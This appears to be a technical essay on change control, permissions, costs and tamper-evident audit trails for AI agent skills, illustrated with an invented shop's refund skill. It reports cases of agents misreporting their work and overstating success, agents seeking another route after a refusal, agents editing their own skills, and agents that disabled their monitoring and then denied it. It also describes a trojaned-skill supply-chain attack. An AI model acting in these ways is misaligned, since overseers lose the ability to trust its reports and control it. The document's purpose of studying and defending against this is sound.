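| Formal | A machine-checked proof covers the skill's behavior | If the action is outside the list |

Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration. To reach the tested level, a skill must take actions in the trials that match the approved entries in an audit log. The trials check the action and its target but not the action's content, so a skill that refunds the wrong amount to the right customer could pass. A high level means that a skill stays within its permissions, but the regression tests still have to show that it does its job.

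Any edit returns a skill to the unverified level until someone checks it again, because the signature and test result apply only to the exact bytes that were checked. This is stricter than common practice. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) describes a life cycle in which a new version inherits the trust that earlier versions earned, even if its permissions have changed. Someone could exploit this by publishing a harmless skill, waiting until people trust it, and then adding an upload to an outside server. An honest reviser can cause the same problem by accident. For example, the trials of version 7 of the refund skill didn't test how the agent uses the exchange-rate tool that was added later.

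Software can't reliably tell a corrected typo from a change of meaning, so either edit should mean starting again, even though this seems excessive for a typo. The operator can save effort when restoring the level. Automated trials can rerun after every edit, and a signer who examined the previous version can start with the differences between the two.

Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the open-source software the scheme is modeled on, so it stands to benefit if others adopt the scheme. The case for voiding old results doesn't depend on that software, but nobody has yet shown that the levels reduce harm in ordinary use.

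### Approval fatigue

Strict permission rules protect the user only if someone reads the prompts. In a study of 16 people who use AI agents, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval. Without automatic approval, some sessions would have produced hundreds of prompts.

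Clicking to approve an action is weak evidence of consent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people who repeatedly approve the same action may be tired or in a hurry, and that software shouldn't infer their preferences from those approvals. "Always allow" makes the problem worse because it reduces fatigue by silently widening what the agent may do, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes. But automatic approval doesn't always mean inattention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often and also interrupted the agent more often.

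These findings concern prompts during a run. Questions about revisions are much rarer: SchemaCaps would have produced 645 across 39 servers in 21 months, or about 17 per server. Metere argues that checking a skill once, before it runs, can remove many later prompts that would come while the user is busy. On that view, strict review of revisions helps reduce approval fatigue.

The argument holds only if the operator keeps the number of questions low. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that even 645 questions could lead people to approve without reading, and they didn't test which questions users would find unnecessary. Full pinning is harder to justify for most tools, since 807 of its 2,004 questions concerned only a new description or title. Those extra questions are probably worth answering for a tool that moves money. For other tools, an operator could ask only about widenings and use automated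 tests to check the other changes.

The operator can also combine related questions. For example, one decision could have covered the two arguments that a server added to 37 tools. In 31 of the 105 reports involving user review, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information, for example because it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do. A request to approve "refund skill, version 8" also leaves out what the reviewer needs to make a decision, such as "adds network access to one outside host".

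Offering narrow permissions also seems to help. In *Options, Not Clicks*, people granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often when the prompts offered suitable limits. The study had only 16 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### The permission change in version 8

The table below shows invented entries that the shop's record for version 8 could contain. It lists only the changes from version 7, which already had permission to look up orders and call the refund tool.

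| Field | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | No exchange-rate tool | tool.invoke(exchange-rate tool) and net.egress(exchange-rate host) |
| Granted | Network access to the shop's own systems | The same, plus the exchange-rate company's host |
| Used in 100 test runs | No calls to the exchange-rate tool | Calls on 16 foreign-currency orders and three dollar orders |
| Data sent to the company | None | Two currency codes |
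| Verification level | Tested | Unverified until the trials are complete |
| Approval | Earlier approval for version 7 | Payments manager, for this host only |

The record should list both the tool and the host. Permission to call the tool doesn't limit where else the agent can connect, and the refund skill includes a script, so the agent can already run programs. Anthropic similarly warns that in Claude Code, a rule limiting web requests to one site has little effect if the agent can also use the shell. The shop should therefore enforce the limit in the sandbox, with a list of permitted hosts. The list also helps if the exchange-rate tool fails or the shop later blocks it. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way after a refusal, and this one might try to get the rate from a website.

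The entry for used permissions shows that version 8 called the exchange-rate tool for three dollar orders, although it should do so only if the currencies differ. All three are among the five dollar orders that version 8 broke. The permission was appropriate for the skill but unnecessary for those tasks, and the reviser can start looking for the error at those calls.

Metere's rule would require approval for every refund until version 8 passes its trials, because the shop can't take a payment back on its own. Employees at a busy shop would soon be clicking through dozens of prompts a day, so the shop should finish the trials before release. If it later restores version 7, it also has to remove the exchange-rate host from the sandbox's list. Restoring the skill folder wouldn't remove the host, and the agent would keep access that no current skill needs.

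The approval should also cover the exact schema of the exchange-rate tool, which accepts only two currency codes. Suppose the company later adds an optional free-text "reference" field. Every old call would still work, but the agent could now put a customer's name or order number there. SchemaCaps would suspend the tool, and the payments manager could accept the update on the condition that the agent leaves the field empty.

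## What a revision costs

Version 8 of the invented shop's refund skill has one-time costs before release and recurring costs on every run afterward. None of the change-control rules compared earlier requires a record of these costs. A few lines in the version record are enough, as long as they list the two kinds separately.

### Four costs, paid at different times

The amounts below are invented.

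| Cost | What the shop pays for | When it pays | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing | An hour of matching tickets to runs, and model use | Once | $45 |
| Testing | 600 test runs at $0.40 each | Once, and again if the model or a tool changes | $240 |
| Reviewing | Half an hour of the payments manager's time | Once | $30 |
| Carrying | Extra text and tool calls | On every later run | At least $10.80 a month |

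The 600 runs come from 100 orders, two versions and three repeats. The shop's earlier test, without repeats, would have cost $80.

An automatic loop also incurs testing costs for candidates it never releases. In experiments by Liu, Su and colleagues, only one candidate in seven beat the previous best validation score. If each candidate needed a $240 test, each improvement would cost about $1,700 in testing. Reusing tests reduces the overhead, which Yi and colleagues report as about 14% with tests kept across versions and 23% with new tests for each edit.

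Review time is harder to measure. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* reports median review times of under four hours for code changes in five harness projects, but that is elapsed time, and much of it may be waiting. An operator who wants the working time has to ask reviewers how long they spent.

### What the added text buys

Wang and colleagues measured how the revisions they had tested for compliance changed token use. On 16 open models, the new version of a skill increased the input for a single answer by 18 to 19%. The answers became slightly shorter, because a model explains less when the skill specifies which command to run. In one project, a rule to run "allium check" cut the average answer from 201 to 81 tokens and raised compliance from 7% to 99%.

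The researchers detected no increase in token use in runs of many steps. Average token use changed by between −2.3% and +3.0% across four agents, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than about 12%. The agents ran fewer commands with the new version, which offset the longer text. Loading the body of the old skill raised token use by 50% on average compared with loading only its name and description. If an edit to a skill's description makes the agent open the skill more often, it could therefore increase token use more than a long addition to the body would.

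To compare cost with benefit, Wang and colleagues calculate the added tokens per additional compliant response:

(change in input tokens + change in output tokens) / change in compliance rate.

For Qwen 2.5-7B, average input rose from 1,522 to 1,811 tokens, output fell from 160 to 149, and compliance rose by 0.395. That is a net increase of 278 tokens, or about 700 tokens per unit of compliance gained. Across the 16 models, this ratio ranged from 633 to 891.

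These figures apply only to requests that need the new rule. If a quarter of requests need it, as Wang and colleagues estimate, and the rule does nothing for the rest, the 700-token figure rises to about 2,800. The measure also counts input and output tokens equally, although output tokens cost several times more. It gives no useful value if compliance doesn't improve.

Adding a rule improved compliance in 58% of rule-model pairs. In another 20%, it lengthened the prompt without a detectable gain, though some small gains may have gone unnoticed because each model answered only five times per version. Of the 55 rules that added tokens without a detectable gain on at least half the models, 27 described something the models already did, and the other 28 had no effect. A maintainer could test removing the first kind and rewriting the second.

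Version 8 lengthens the refund skill's body from 1,200 to 1,380 tokens. It gets seven more refunds right on the 100 stored orders, so counting the added text once per run gives 180 / 0.07, or about 2,600 tokens per additional correct refund. On live orders, version 8 gets about five fewer refunds right in every 100, which makes the ratio negative and useless to the shop. The record should therefore give the change in tokens and the change in correct results separately.

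### Extra steps can cost more than extra words

Words added in a revision can raise costs through the extra work they cause, as well as through their length. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested context files, the standing instructions a coding agent loads for every task in a repository. Files written by a language model raised the average cost by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on another, with no significant change in success. Files written by developers raised it slightly less, and their small gain in success could also be due to chance.

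The developers' files averaged only 641 words. Most of the cost seems to come from what the agents did after reading them. They ran more tests, searched and read more files, and, in the two models measured, used more reasoning tokens. The agents were following the files' instructions. For example, when a file mentioned the tool uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise.

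Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, found the same pattern among skills. They collected 182 cases in which an agent solved a task with one skill but used more tokens and more time than with another skill or none. In each case, either token use or time at least doubled. Extra procedure was the main cause in 114 cases, including 67 of excessive checking. Longer context was the main cause in 46, and repairing software dependencies in 22. The twofold cutoff probably overrepresents cases caused by extra procedure, because added text alone rarely doubles the tokens or time a run uses.

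An instruction can also remove steps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a short repository-specific command may prevent failed exploration and lower total cost. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no gain in correctness from context files, but one way of supplying them reduced wasted runs of the full test suite. The rules that Wang and colleagues tested named exact commands and files, which may explain why their agents needed fewer steps. A reviser should be more suspicious of general advice such as "verify everything before finishing".

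Small additions to a harness can accumulate. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* ran 35 releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness, with the same model on the same 50 tasks. Average use rose from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones, with no significant trend in the share of tasks solved. The opening prompt grew by about 8% and the number of turns by 18%. These increases multiply because the harness resends the prompt and the conversation so far on every turn.

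One release raised the agent's token use by 52% in a day, while the agent still solved 26% of tasks. The release included rewritten search tools and a new format for tool output. Every change had passed the project's automated checks, which tested whether the code worked but didn't measure token use. Running the study's 50 tasks twice takes roughly 40 to 70 million tokens per release, so a project that releases several times a week may not want to do this for each one. Running a few fixed tasks with a token limit would take fewer tokens and could serve as a first check for a jump that large.

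### The refund skill's monthly bill

Suppose the refund skill runs 20,000 times a month and input costs $3 per million tokens. If the harness sent the extra 180 tokens once per run, they would add 3.6 million tokens a month, which would cost $10.80. The $240 test would cost about the same as 22 months of the added text.

But a harness usually resends the skill body with every model call. With eight calls per run after the skill loads, the monthly cost rises to $86.40, and within three months the added text has cost more than the test.

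Prompt caching lowers this cost again. The model's provider stores its computation for the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt starts with exactly the same text. Anthropic charges 125% of the normal input price to store text for five minutes. Reading the cached text costs 10% of the normal price on most of its models and 2.5 to 5% on several recent ones. If the first of the eight calls stores the new text and the other seven read it at 10%, the text costs as much per run as 180 × (1.25 + 7 × 0.1) = 351 tokens at full price.

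| How the harness sends the 180 tokens | Full-price equivalent per run | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 180 tokens | $10.80 |
| In eight calls, without caching | 1,440 tokens | $86.40 |
| In eight calls, with caching | 351 tokens | $21.06 |

An extra call still costs more than the extra text. Suppose each call sends 10,000 tokens. If a revision adds one call to every run, reading those tokens from the cache costs $60 a month, almost three times as much as the 180 tokens of extra text.

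Version 8 sometimes adds a call to the exchange-rate tool. In the tests, it made this call for 16 of 20 foreign-currency orders and 3 of 80 dollar orders. At those rates, with 2% of live orders in foreign currencies, it would make 320 useful calls and 735 unnecessary ones a month. At one cent per call, these would cost the company $10.55 a month, including $7.35 for the unnecessary calls.

Mistakes cost much more than any of these amounts. Five fewer correct refunds in every 100 means about 1,000 more wrong refunds a month. If each costs $5 to fix, the shop loses about $5,000 a month, while skipping the test would save only $240.

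### When caching fails, and when shortening doesn't help

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Break the Cache* that caching cut the cost of research agents with long system prompts by 41 to 80%. A revision can lose that saving by changing text near the start of the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the prompt is ordered as tools, system prompt, then messages, so changing a tool definition invalidates the cache for everything after it. A skill body that loads during the conversation leaves the earlier text cached. The loss from a single edit is temporary, but text that changes on every call prevents reuse each time.

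If a harness revision put the exact time at the start of the shop's prompt, the provider would charge full price for all 10,000 tokens on every call. At eight calls per run, the monthly input cost would rise from $1,170 to $4,800, and the agent would still give the same answers. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten agent projects, and 108 of them had caused no error. Of the 120, 23 affected how the software counted or displayed cached tokens, so an operator should occasionally compare recorded costs with the provider's invoice.

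Caching also weakens the case for shortening a skill. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, gave agents original and shortened skills for 40 tasks. Some versions were 54% shorter, but none lowered the average cost. On the smaller model, a task cost $0.0062 with the original skill and $0.0066 to $0.0075 with the shortened ones. The provider billed 95% of input at the cached rate, so the cuts removed some of the cheapest tokens. Rewriting the skills with a language model cost $5.40 for all 40 tasks. With the rewritten skills, the smaller model solved 29 to 38% of the tasks, down from 42.5%, though part of that drop could be chance.

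Other studies are more favorable. *SkillReducer* (2026) shortened skill bodies by 39% and reports slightly better quality, though a shorter skill doesn't necessarily cost less to run. *What Should a Skill Remember?* (2026) also counted the cost of the agent's later work and saved 7% overall by choosing a rewriting strategy for each skill. One fixed strategy shortened the skills but made the later work more expensive. Anyone who shortens a skill to save money should therefore compare the full cost of running it before and after the change.

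### What the record itself costs

Software can fill in much of a version record with almost no extra work. It can compute the hashes, diff and permission changes, record the time, and copy the parent's identifier, the model and harness versions, and the test results. Lin and colleagues put each logical edit in its own Git commit, which gave them file-level diffs and rollback without extra work.

Providers return token counts with each response, so software can also fill in the cost of the test runs. The record should keep separate counts for uncached input, cache writes, cache reads and output, along with the number of model calls and the date of the prices. With only a dollar total, nobody could tell later whether the agent did more work or the provider changed its prices.

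These measurements are more reliable than the reviser's estimate. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents' predictions of their own token use correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use. Comparing averages can also mislead, because failed runs tend to be long. In the Qwen Code study, unsolved tasks used 2.7 times as many tokens as solved ones. A revision that fixes failures may therefore lower the average even if it adds tokens to every successful run. The record should also compare the versions on cases that both solved.

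The declared fields cost more because someone has to find the evidence, predict the effects and list what the tests left out. Suppose this takes an employee 15 minutes, or $10, and saves three hours, or $120, if someone later has to investigate. The work pays for itself if the chance of an investigation is more than one in 12. It is easily worth doing for version 8, which moves money and contacts a new company, but probably not for a corrected spelling in a reference file that the agent rarely opens.

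For minor edits, the shop could keep all the computed fields and ask only for a one-line reason. Wang and colleagues provide some support for this. In their study, revisions that changed only prose or examples altered compliance with a skill's existing rules by less than two percentage points on average. But it is hard to decide which edits are minor. The study's software often missed changed rules, so similar software would allow the short form for some edits that need a full record. The shop could let writers choose the short form, exclude any edit that affects permissions, tools, scripts or a skill's description, and have a second person check a random sample of the rest.

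If an automatic loop produced 200 candidate revisions a month, having an employee complete every record would cost $2,000. Software can instead save the text and test results of all 200, and the employee can complete the declared fields only for the few that the shop intends to release.

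## Keeping the audit trail complete and trustworthy

Software can easily fill in most of a version record, but the record is only useful as evidence if people can still rely on it months later. An auditor who reads the invented shop's trail needs to know that nobody has altered an entry, that none is missing, who wrote each one, and in what order the events happened.

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim can be checked only if it first names its policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes them. For example, "A person approves every revision" could become "The payments manager approved the folder hash of every refund skill that went live in March, before it went live." If the approval records for March are complete, one version that went live without a recorded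 approval contradicts this claim. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence of every deployment, including any the shop failed to record. If a necessary record is missing, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

### Three linked entries

A hash chain makes alterations detectable because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The shop's trail for version 8 might begin like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

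| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviser submits version 8, folder hash 4c7e | None | a41c |
| 2 | Payments manager approves 4c7e | a41c | 7d02 |
| 3 | Version 8 goes live | 7d02 | c9e8 |

Software computes each entry's hash from its number, its content and the previous entry's hash. Suppose an employee later changes the approver in entry 2. The recomputed hash is 58f3, which doesn't match the stored 7d02. The employee could store 58f3 instead, but entry 3 would still contain 7d02 as its previous hash. To hide the change, the employee would also have to rewrite entry 3, which would change that entry's hash from c9e8.

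Anyone who has kept a copy of the latest hash, c9e8, can therefore detect any change to the earlier entries, although the chain doesn't prevent such changes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents that recomputes its whole chain from the start and reports the first break. The system distinguishes a gap in the numbering from a wrong previous hash or an altered entry.

An operator can also include a secret key in the calculation, so that someone who edits the log without the key can't produce valid hashes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 trials of tampering with such logs by editing, deleting or swapping entries or forging hashes. The check caught every attempt, but no trial removed the end of a log.

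### A missing end and a second history

If someone deletes the last entry in a three-entry log, the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that a log with its end cut off looks the same as a shorter log. Detecting the cut requires storing the latest hash and the number of entries where the log's administrator can't change them. This also protects against an administrator who holds the secret key and could otherwise rewrite the chain from any point.

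The operator might send the outside copy to another company or to storage that blocks deletion for a fixed period. Sending it more often leaves less time to alter entries beforehand. If the operator sends the latest hash every midnight, an administrator can still rewrite that day's entries until then.

One outside copy may not be enough if the operator keeps two chains. The shop could show its auditor a chain in which the payments manager approved version 8 and show its bank a chain without that entry, and each would pass its own check. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge this limit in SchemaCaps, which saves a signed, chained receipt for each decision about a changed tool. The receipts reveal tampering with one client's log, including missing entries at the end, but not whether different clients received different histories.

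A transparency log can help keep the audit trail complete and trustworthy. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of such logs, people can verify that entries are only ever added, look up information, and check that everyone receives the same content. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, works this way.

These logs usually arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree. Software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until one root hash remains. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one, the operator needs only about 20 hashes. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) describes Crosby and Wallach's history tree, which extends this idea to allow a short proof that a later log contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged. If the auditor and the bank compare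 root hashes and the shop can't prove that one history extends the other, they know the shop showed them different histories.

The protection depends on people comparing the hashes. For a single shop, sending the latest hash to both the auditor and the bank is probably enough. A public log makes more sense for a marketplace that distributes skills to thousands of strangers, because no user can tell what the others received.

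### Events that nobody recorded

Hashes can't reveal an event that was never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The log protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that all of them do.

An auditor can't find missing events without a second record from a different writer. *Hearsay* (2026) considers a harness that may omit, invent or alter entries in its own log. The harness still has to call the model, so a separate process can record every request and reply. Software then compares the two records. The harness has omitted anything that appears only in the outside record, and has invented or altered anything that appears only in its own.

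The comparison shouldn't depend on someone's reading of the two records. In *Hearsay*, giving examiners the outside record along with the harness's log didn't improve their results. Most of what they cited from the outside record was the agent's own words, which prove only that the agent produced them.

For revisions, the installed files can serve as the second record. Every night, software can compute the hash of the refund skill's folder on the server and compare it with the latest deployment entry. If the trail has 4c7e and the server has a different hash, someone changed the skill without recording it. Conversely, a deployment entry with no matching files may mean the release failed. The shop can compare tool definitions and permission settings in the same way.

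A nightly check would miss an edit that someone made in the morning and undid in the afternoon. The harness should therefore also compute the skill's hash at each load and record it in the run log. Neither check is reliable if the agent can edit the program that performs it.

### Who wrote an entry, and when

A digital signature can identify who wrote an entry, which a hash can't do. The writer signs the entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. A shared secret key gives weaker evidence of authorship because everyone who can check an entry can also forge one.

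Even a valid signature proves only that someone used the key. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before it is sent. For one such email, the agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's name from the agent's own chat window. The firm's authorization server, which issues the permissions, has none covering that email, so sending it broke the policy despite the apparent approval in the log.

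The shop should likewise take approvals from a separate system that the payments manager signs in to, and the agent should have no access to the manager's key. Each approval should cover the exact folder hash, not just the version number.

The chain also fixes the order in which entries arrived, since entry 3 can't contain the hash of entry 2 before entry 2 exists. Entries may arrive in a different order from the events they record. If the approval system was offline, an approval given before a release could arrive an hour after the release. The trail should record both when an event happened and when its entry arrived. An outside timestamp service, one of the options in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), can sign a hash together with the time. The signature proves that the entry existed by then, so an approval written in June can't have a March timestamp from the service.

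Different parts of the trail need different writers:

| Part | Writer |
|---|---|
| Reason and predicted effects | The reviser, whether a person or an agent |
| Hashes, differences and test results | The test system |
| Approval or refusal | The sign-in system, after the approver decides |
| Deployment or rollback | The program that installs the files |
| Correction | The original writer, in a new entry |

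Nobody should be able to edit an existing entry, and the revising agent should be able to submit only its own part. Agents should be kept away from the controls because they may tamper with them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

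### When an agent tries to edit a loaded skill

Comparing hashes finds an unrecorded edit only after someone has made it. Metere proposes a rule that would also record the attempt. Once the harness has loaded a skill, the agent may not change the skill's content or declared permissions on its own for the rest of the session. Every attempt requires a decision to approve or refuse it, whether the agent uses a file tool, calls the harness directly or changes the file as a side effect of another action. The log records the decision, even if it is to refuse, and the hashes before and after the change. An approved edit creates a new version, which must regain its verification level before the next session.

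Suppose the refund agent tries to delete the currency check from version 8 and the payments manager rejects the change. The installed files stay the same, so comparing them would not reveal the attempt. The shop would still want to know about it, because a customer's message might have prompted it and the agent might try again.

The rule is difficult to enforce if the agent can run programs. The harness may receive only a command to run a script, with no indication that the script rewrites SKILL.md. It also can't compute the hash of the changed file without first running the script in a sandbox. A simpler safeguard is to let the agent submit proposals but have a different account publish them. The harness can then log the full text of each proposal, and the operating system can log attempts to write directly to the skill folder.

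### Matching the log to what happened

Metere also proposes a test of whether a log matches what actually changed. Software takes snapshots of a chosen set of objects, such as files, before and after a run. It lists each change as an operation and a target, for example "overwrite SKILL.md". It then uses the log to list the irreversible actions that were approved and that the harness recorded as successful. The two lists must match one to one, counting repeats.

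| Failure | In the log | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bypasses approval | Nothing | Overwrite SKILL.md |
| Someone forges an entry | Overwrite SKILL.md | Nothing |
| An approved action fails silently | Overwrite SKILL.md | Nothing |
| An action reaches the wrong target | Overwrite return-rules.md | Overwrite SKILL.md |

A forged entry and a silent failure look identical here, so the test can detect a problem without identifying its cause.

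Metere tried the test on 27,000 automated runs. A fifth were clean, and each of the others had one planted failure of a kind listed in the table. The test caught every planted failure and raised no false alarms. Any of these failures makes the lists unequal by definition, so the result mostly confirms that the software compares lists correctly.

In a separate experiment, language models wrote the attacks. A harness that combined the test with an audit log and a scanner for sensitive data stopped 76.3% of them and blocked no legitimate requests. Metere says the rest, such as refusals and malformed requests, failed to produce a real fault.

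The criterion has four known gaps. An agent can write the wrong content to the right target, such as by refunding the wrong amount. An agent can read private data and send it out without changing any object in the set. An outside party can change an object after the first snapshot but before the agent acts, which the test would attribute to the agent. An attacker's change can also coincide with an approved action on the same target, so the lists match even though the agent didn't make the change.

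For skill files, an operator can check the content by adding hashes to the comparison. If the payments manager approved the version with hash 4c7e, the folder must have that hash after the edit. Refund amounts need a similar check, and the observed amount should come from the payment company's records because the agent can't change them.

### How often agents misdescribe their changes

Studies of agent-written descriptions give very different error rates, largely because they count different things. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting. The study's software flagged 406 descriptions (1.7%) as clearly inconsistent with the code, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

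The software compared the length of the description with the size of the change, the file types mentioned with those modified, and the wording with the kind of task, without interpreting the code. In a sample that people had labeled, it missed 45% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms, so the true rate is probably higher than 1.7%.

Gong and colleagues also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, and in 22.0% it left out significant ones. Omissions are more dangerous in a version record, because a reviewer who looks for a claimed change will notice that it is missing, but may never look for a new tool call that the description doesn't mention.

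*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' reports against the full record of the work. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more. The rate is high partly because the reports cover whether the change works as well as what the agent did. In a separate collection of claims that agents had admitted were wrong, 69.3% overstated the success of the work, while only 3.8% misreported which actions the agent had taken. The sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, so rates may differ elsewhere.

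Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One agent reported that a fix was live and healthy in production, but the health check had tested an older version and the new one hadn't started. Another reported that a fix was "already on that PR", although the maintainers had merged that pull request over an hour before the fix existed. Recording the hash of the tested or merged version beside each claim would have exposed both errors.

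Agents' inaccurate reports of their own work don't seem to be disappearing. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. Inaccurate self-reports occurred in 22.6% of these episodes, and that share grew over time even as the episodes became less common overall.

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, found false or inconsistent statements in 14.2% to 21.6% of generated commit messages. The three models had at most eight billion parameters, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. Reviewers also have more claims to check in agents' messages because they are longer. In *Agent or Human?* (2026), a typical Claude Code commit message has 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's in the same repository.

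### Why declared and computed fields should stay separate

These error rates are a reason to record the reviser's statements separately from the facts that software derives. If an agent combines the reason, the changed files and the test results in one summary, a reader can't tell which parts someone has checked. Separate fields let software compare the two. For example, if the reviser declared "no new tools" but software found a call to the exchange-rate tool, the comparison would stop version 8 before a person had to read it.

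*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests agents that build and improve other agents, includes two reports that would have misled a reviewer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash left out four regressions that were in its own development record for the version it delivered. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Computed test results, stored with file hashes, would have exposed both problems. In all nine unsupported reports, the agent claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. A reviewer with little time should therefore check claims of success first.

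A second language model's opinion is less reliable than a field computed by a program. In *VeeReview* (2026), a model that checked pull requests for tests reported 77 times that the author had added none, but in 21 of those cases the pull request contained a test file. A program could check this by listing the changed files. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that model judges tend to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the agent has finished.

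Models can still help check claims that simple programs can't. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the record of the work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Its output belongs in a third kind of field, labeled as a model's judgment, with the model's version and the passages it relied on.

Computed fields can also be wrong, for instance if a script hashes the wrong folder, but anyone with the same files can repeat the calculation and find the error. The declared fields are still necessary because nobody can compute the reason for a revision from the files.

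### How long to keep the trail

Version records are small, so operators can keep them indefinitely. Operators should keep the skill files for as long as any run log refers to them or anyone might want to restore them. Run logs are larger and contain customers' details, so operators have good reason to delete them sooner.

Different retention periods can break the links between records. Suppose the invented shop deletes its run logs after six months, the minimum under the AI Act for high-risk systems, but customers can dispute a refund for 18 months. In the tenth month, the shop would still have every version of the refund skill but couldn't tell which one had handled the disputed order. To avoid this, it could keep each run's order number, skill hash, amount sent and time for the full 18 months.

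Deleting old entries would also break the hash chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* instead encrypts the sensitive content. After a set period, it clears that content but keeps the rest of the entry, and records the erasure in a new entry. The chain still passes its check because each entry's hash covers a hash of the content, not the encrypted text.

### Evidence from private conversations

The best evidence for a revision is often a customer's conversation with the agent, which may contain a name, an address or details of a purchase. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts such content by default and can disclose a single event to an auditor without revealing the rest. If the operator publishes anything, it should publish only hashes. Even then, someone who suspects that a customer wrote a particular short complaint could hash the same words and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the text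 before hashing prevents this, provided the operator keeps the value secret and erases it along with the text.

Once the shop has erased the four complaints behind version 8, the trail can still prove that four tickets existed and that an employee matched three of them to wrong refunds, but a later auditor can't check whether the employee was right. In Zhao's terms, a claim that depends on the tickets becomes undecidable.

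The shop can reduce the loss before it erases anything. A second employee can check the tickets and sign a finding that omits personal details, such as "paid in euros, received the dollar figure, confirmed from the payment record". The shop can also turn each failure into a test order with an invented customer but the real currencies and amounts. The test would show that version 7 fails on such an order, but it wouldn't show that a customer ever placed one.

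Personal details can also end up in the skill. A revising agent might copy a customer's message into SKILL.md as an example, and every later version that kept the example would include the customer's name. Removing the name from the stored files would change their hashes, so the shop could no longer restore those exact versions or verify their test results. The shop should therefore scan new text for personal details before approving it, when removing a name takes only another edit.

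## Using the records in review, approval and investigation

A reviewer needs the version record before a revision goes live, and an investigator needs it after something goes wrong. Both will want the whole record in one place, with each field marked as declared or computed.

### The complete record for version 8

These are the invented shop's entries for version 8 of its refund skill, as they stand when the revision is ready for a decision.

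| Field | Entry | Declared or computed |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier and time of submission | R-0008, with date and time | Computed |
| Label | Version 8 | Declared |
| Content | Folder hash 4c7e; only SKILL.md differs from the parent | Computed |
| Parent | Record R-0007, folder hash 91ab | Computed |
| Reason | Version 7 sent dollar figures for euro payments in 12 runs | Declared |
| Evidence | Four tickets, three of them matched to wrong refunds; 12 failed runs; 20 correct dollar runs | Declared, with run hashes computed |
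| Human instruction | None on which day's exchange rate to use | Declared |
| Proposer and writer | Support team lead; revising agent | Declared, with accounts computed |
| Predicted benefit | Ten listed fixes; 86 to 90 passes in 100 | Declared |
| Predicted regressions | Four listed orders | Declared |
| Test conditions | Refund tests, version 3; one run per order; model, harness and settings | Computed |
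| Test result | 87 passes, up from 80; 12 orders fixed and five broken | Computed |
| Result by currency | Foreign: 12 of 20 pass, up from none. Dollars: 75 of 80 pass, down from 80 | Computed |
| Not tested | Orders that also need the exchange skill | Declared |
| Permissions requested | Exchange-rate tool and its host | Declared |
| Permissions used | Tool called on 16 foreign orders and three dollar orders; two currency codes sent | Computed |
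| Verification level | Unverified | Computed |
| One-time cost | $45 to produce; $80 for 200 test runs | Staff time declared, model use computed |
| Running cost | 180 more tokens in the skill body; one cent per exchange-rate call | Computed |
| Change type | Normal | Declared |
| Rollback condition | Two wrong dollar refunds among the first 500 | Declared |
| Decision | Pending with the payments manager | Declared, with account and time computed |

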